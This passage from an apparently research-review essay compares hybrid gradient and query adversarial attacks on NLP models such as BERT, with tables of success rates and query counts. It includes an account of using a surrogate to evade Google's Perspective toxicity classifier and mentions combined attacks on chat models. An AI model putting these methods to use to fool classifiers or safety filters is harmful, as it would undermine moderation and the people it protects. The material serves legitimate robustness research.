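Checking the shortlist therefore does more damage than trusting the gradient alone when edits are tightly limited, because an attack that needs fewer flips will break more texts. With ten texts, HotFlip+ took 2.8 times as long as HotFlip, but the extra time alone probably doesn't explain the result, because going from five texts to ten doubled the time and saved only 0.1 flips. Gil and colleagues didn't run a search without gradients for the same length of time, so we can't tell from this experiment whether HotFlip+ would beat the best query attack.

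### Using gradients only to rank words

A simpler hybrid changes only how a query attack ranks words. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, did this to TextFooler by ranking words with a single gradient. The modified attack took 8,760 seconds against BERT on 1,000 IMDB reviews, compared with 17,268 for the original.

Yoo and Qi wanted a faster attack for adversarial training, where the developer needs new examples in every round. At those speeds, attacking 4,000 reviews, a fifth of their IMDB training set, would take about 19 hours with the original ranking and ten with the gradient ranking. They don't report a success rate for the modified TextFooler, but Yoo and colleagues measured both the success rate and the number of queries for the same change in their earlier comparison of search methods. These are more of their results for BERT.

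| Texts and candidates | Success: deletion | Success: gradient | Queries: deletion | Queries: gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, WordNet | 54.3% | 53.7% | 238 | 94 |
| Yelp, HowNet | 91.9% | 77.6% | 364 | 189 |
| MR, embeddings | 17.0% | 19.8% | 29 | 14 |
| MR, WordNet | 54.0% | 53.4% | 40 | 24 |
| MR, HowNet | 53.6% | 56.6% | 59 | 46 |

Gradient ranking changes success by at most three percentage points in four of the five rows, and three points on MR is only 15 of the 500 texts. In the fifth row, Yelp with HowNet, it lowers success by 14 points. Attacking words in a poor order can lower success there even without a cap on queries, probably because the attack uses up the permitted change in meaning on words that matter little. Even in that row, gradient ranking takes fewer queries per broken text, about 244 compared with 396. It is a good choice for someone who needs many examples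 quickly, but it doesn't consistently increase damage.

### Preparing texts on a surrogate

An attacker without the target's weights can take gradients from a surrogate, then query the target to find which of the resulting texts work. GBDA suits this because it produces a probability distribution from which the attacker can draw as many texts as needed. Guo and colleagues optimised the distribution on GPT-2 and then sent up to 1,000 draws per text to BERT, stopping at the first one BERT misclassified. Their method needed only BERT's labels, whereas the query attacks they compared it with used confidence scores.

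The table shows accuracy under attack. BERT-ATTACK was the strongest of their three query attacks in every row.

| Texts | GBDA with BERT's gradients | GBDA with GPT-2's gradients | Queries | BERT-ATTACK | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 3.5% | 8.8% | 107 | 10.6% | 213 |
| Yelp | 4.4% | 2.6% | 43 | 5.1% | 273 |
| IMDB | 1.8% | 8.5% | 116 | 11.4% | 454 |
| MNLI, hypothesis | 5.5% | 2.3% | 37 | 7.9% | 19 |
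| MNLI, premise | 11.3% | 10.8% | 133 | 11.9% | 44 |

The transfer attack did more damage than BERT-ATTACK in all five rows, by 1.1 to 5.6 percentage points. It also used far fewer queries on the first three datasets, but two to three times as many on MNLI. However, BERT-ATTACK's much stronger result on IMDB in Gaiński and Bałazy's tests suggests that looser limits could easily erase a lead of this size.

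GBDA did more damage to BERT on Yelp and MNLI when it used GPT-2's gradients than when it used BERT's own. GPT-2's gradients are unlikely to be better for attacking BERT, but the transfer attack could draw ten times as many texts, and its edits were heavier. On Yelp, its texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.83, compared with 0.94 for the white-box attack. More attempts and heavier edits can therefore outweigh the loss of access to the target model's gradients.

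The attack also depends on a surrogate that resembles the target. When Guo and colleagues used a GPT-2 surrogate trained on IMDB reviews to attack a BERT trained on Yelp, the target's accuracy was still 26.1% after an average of 319 queries. All three query attacks lowered it further. When the surrogate was trained on Yelp and the target on IMDB, accuracy fell to 11.1%, about the same as with BERT-ATTACK.

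Gil and colleagues instead trained a network, DistFlip, to imitate HotFlip. They ran HotFlip on toxic comments from the surrogate's training data and trained DistFlip to predict each flip. DistFlip was 19 to 39 times faster than ordinary HotFlip but needed slightly more flips; its best version averaged 5.05.

Gil and colleagues then used DistFlip against Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity. They edited 136 toxic comments until the surrogate no longer classified them as toxic, then submitted them to Perspective. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.67, and 42% of the comments lost their "toxic" label, including those that moved to "uncertain" (scores between 0.3 and 0.7). Changing "die" to "dke" in one comment lowered its score from 0.82 to 0.32. These results show that the edits transfer, but they didn't try a query attack on the same comments, so we don't know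 whether the edits do more damage than queries would.

### Continuing from a text that failed to transfer

Unlike GBDA and DistFlip, the attack in *Textual Adversarial Attacking with Limited Queries* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) uses the target's answers to improve a text. The researchers first attacked a local LSTM and sent the altered text to the target, BERT. If BERT still answered correctly, they continued the search from the altered text, trying new words first at the positions that the local attack had changed. They also retrained the LSTM from time to time on BERT's answers.

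All versions in the table use a particle swarm search with HowNet candidates, and each row adds one step to the row above it. The query counts are averages over all the texts attacked, including those where the attack failed. Zhang and colleagues didn't retrain the LSTM for SNLI because it would have taken too long.

| Version | IMDB: success | IMDB: queries | SST-2: success | SST-2: queries | SNLI: success | SNLI: queries |
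|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack BERT directly | 99.5% | 879 | 91.1% | 332 | 79.5% | 313 |
| Try the local text first | 99.5% | 781 | 91.1% | 256 | 79.5% | 212 |
| Continue from it if it fails | 99.7% | 603 | 91.9% | 261 | 83.8% | 147 |
| Start with the same positions | 99.7% | 511 | 92.0% | 235 | 84.0% | 142 |
| Retrain the local model | 99.3% | 438 | 92.3% | 154 | – | – |

Using the local model cut queries by at least half on all three datasets. The success rate hardly changed on IMDB and SST-2 but rose by 4.5 points on SNLI, almost entirely because the search continued from texts that had failed to transfer. These texts already contain several edits, so the search may reach combinations it would miss from the original, but it may also change more words in total. Zhang and colleagues report how many words their full method changed but not how many the direct attack changed, so the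 extra edits could explain some of the gain.

The attack on the local model used its confidence scores rather than its gradients. These results are therefore evidence that a surrogate helps, and an attacker might get the same savings without any white-box method.

Saving queries can still increase the total damage if the attacker has a fixed number of them. With 100,000 queries, the direct attack could process about 300 SST-2 texts and succeed on 275, while the full method could process about 650 and succeed on 600. The success rate per text is nearly the same, so a developer who runs both attacks to completion on a fixed set of texts would see almost no difference in the model's accuracy.

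### What the surrogate's gradients contribute

The clearest controlled test used image models. In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) changed only the starting point of existing query attacks, replacing the original image with an adversarial example made using gradients on local models. This cut the average number of queries by more than 75% against ordinary models trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

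They also tried to make a model assign a particular wrong label to images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The local models' examples transferred only 3.4% of the time, while the hybrid attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time. But this compares the hybrid with transfer alone, the weaker of its two parts. Query attacks can also reach high success rates when they start from the original image, so the hybrid's main advantage is again that it needs fewer queries.

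Suya and colleagues tested two other ways to connect the attacks. They retrained the local models on the target's answers, which they didn't find generally useful, although retraining later saved queries in Zhang and colleagues' text experiments. They also used the local gradient to steer the search on the target and found no evidence that this helps. The cosine similarity between the two models' gradients was close to zero, so by HotFlip's estimate, which multiplies a move by the target's gradient, a small step along the local gradient should leave the target's loss almost unchanged. A finished adversarial example can still be a good starting point because the many steps that produced it may have brought the image closer to a boundary that both models share.

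A local model can also show which inputs to attack first. In one ImageNet test, the attacker wanted adversarial examples for any ten of 100 images. Starting with the most promising images took over 70% fewer queries than attacking in random order.

### Twenty queries each

If queries are scarce enough, a surrogate can also raise success on individual texts. Chauhan, Bhukar and Kaul (2021), in *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models*, limited each attack to 20 candidate texts and at most three changed words per text. Their attack uses a separate language model to choose important words and filter the altered texts, then submits up to 20 of them and counts as a success if any one works.

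The table shows the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for XLNet, a language model from 2019. The middle column is for a version of the attack that picks the words at random but keeps the other steps. In QQP, the model has to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Texts | TextFooler | Random words | Words chosen by the separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 5.3 | 14.2 | 22.9 |
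| MNLI | 26.9 | 43.9 | 56.4 |
| QQP | 23.5 | 20.5 | 32.7 |
| QNLI | 2.7 | 8.3 | 13.4 |

The surrogate helps on every dataset, but on SST-2 the attack keeps about half of its lead over TextFooler even when it picks words at random. TextFooler again spends about 17 of its 20 queries ranking the words in an average SST-2 sentence, so much of its poor result comes from a design that doesn't suit so few queries. The surrogate picks words by their attention scores, so this experiment again doesn't measure the value of gradients.

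### Edits from both attacks in one text

An attacker can also run a white-box attack and a black-box attack in turn and keep both sets of edits. Suppose the target labels a review negative with 90% confidence, and each attack produces an edit that alone lowers this to 60%, which is not enough to flip the label. With two labels, the gap between the raw scores is the logarithm of the odds, so each edit reduces it from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, a drop of 1.79. If the effects add up, both edits together bring the gap to −1.38, so confidence in "negative" falls to about 20% and the label flips.

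The combined text succeeds where both attacks fail separately. But either attack might have found a similar pair of edits if allowed a second edit. The effects of the two edits also may not add up, because the second was chosen for a text that didn't contain the first. An attacker can avoid this problem by running the second attack on the output of the first.

In 2025 experiments on chat models, one attack that combined white-box and black-box methods succeeded 91.6% of the time, compared with 58.4% for its black-box part alone. Another combined attack only matched its black-box part. The first result is evidence that combining the methods helped only if the white-box part alone also scored well below 91.6%, because if it scored about the same, the black-box edits added nothing.

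Even a combined attack that beats both of its component attacks may do so because it is allowed to change more words. Two attacks that may each change 15% of the words can change up to 30% between them, and raising the limit from 15% to 30% increased TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 by 24 percentage points. A fair test would limit the combined attack to 15% in total or allow each single attack 30%.

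### "Hybrid" attacks that use only queries

The word "hybrid" in a title doesn't always mean that an attack uses gradients. Yu and colleagues call TextHacker a "hybrid local search algorithm" in its subtitle because it alternates between making small changes to one text and mixing words from two texts. Both steps use only the target's labels.

*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* also combines two query methods. Hybrid Select narrows the text down as BinarySelect does, but can split it into more than two parts. Once the remaining part is shorter than a tenth of the text, it deletes that part's words one at a time. For a 200-word review split into thirds, finding a word takes three rounds of three queries and then about seven more, or about 16 queries instead of 200. Another version makes its first split between sentences. Dynamic Select sets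 the number of parts for each range of text lengths, based on what works best on a separate set of texts.

These methods mainly save queries, and the size of the saving depends on the baseline. The paper reports a reduction of up to 25.82%, with the example of DistilBERT on IMDB, where the count fell from 484 queries with BinarySelect to 362. Compared with the full ranking of every word, which took 425 queries, the saving is about 15%, the success rate is 98% instead of 99%, and 9% of words are changed instead of 7%. Against Llama 3 on the same reviews, the sentence version took 436 to 459 queries, more than the 430 for the full ranking.

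Success rates are about the same in most of the tests, but some are higher and some are lower. Against GPT-2 on IMDB, Hybrid Select with three parts raised the success rate from 90% to 98% and cut queries from 593 to 475. A combination of Hybrid and Dynamic Select succeeded only 69% of the time on the same task.

### The missing comparison at equal effort

None of these text experiments compares a gradient-and-query hybrid with the stronger of its two component attacks while giving both the same total effort and edit budget. Without that control, a higher success rate may only mean that the hybrid searched for longer or changed more words.

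Whether GBDA's transfer attack takes less work than BERT-ATTACK depends on what is counted. On IMDB, GBDA used 116 queries to BERT, while BERT-ATTACK used 454. But GBDA had first taken 100 gradient steps on GPT-2, each with ten samples. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, those steps equal 3,000 forward passes on the attacker's own computer. When they are included, GBDA did nearly seven times as much work as BERT-ATTACK, even before adding the models that each attack uses to keep its texts fluent or find replacements.

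How to measure effort depends on who is attacking. For an outsider who pays for each query, a fair comparison gives each attack the same number of queries to the target. It should also let the query-only attacker search with the same surrogate, using its scores but not its gradients. Otherwise the result mixes the benefit of gradients with the benefit of having a surrogate. For a developer who owns the target, every pass through any of the models counts as effort. The developer could give BERT-ATTACK a wider search, or TextGrad more restarts, until either takes as long as the hybrid.

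The comparison also needs more than one query budget. When Yoo and colleagues varied the budget on Yelp from zero to 20,000 queries, attacks that rank words first succeeded more often at small budgets, but beam search eventually overtook them. A hybrid that starts from a surrogate's text could have a higher success rate after 50 queries but no advantage after 5,000.
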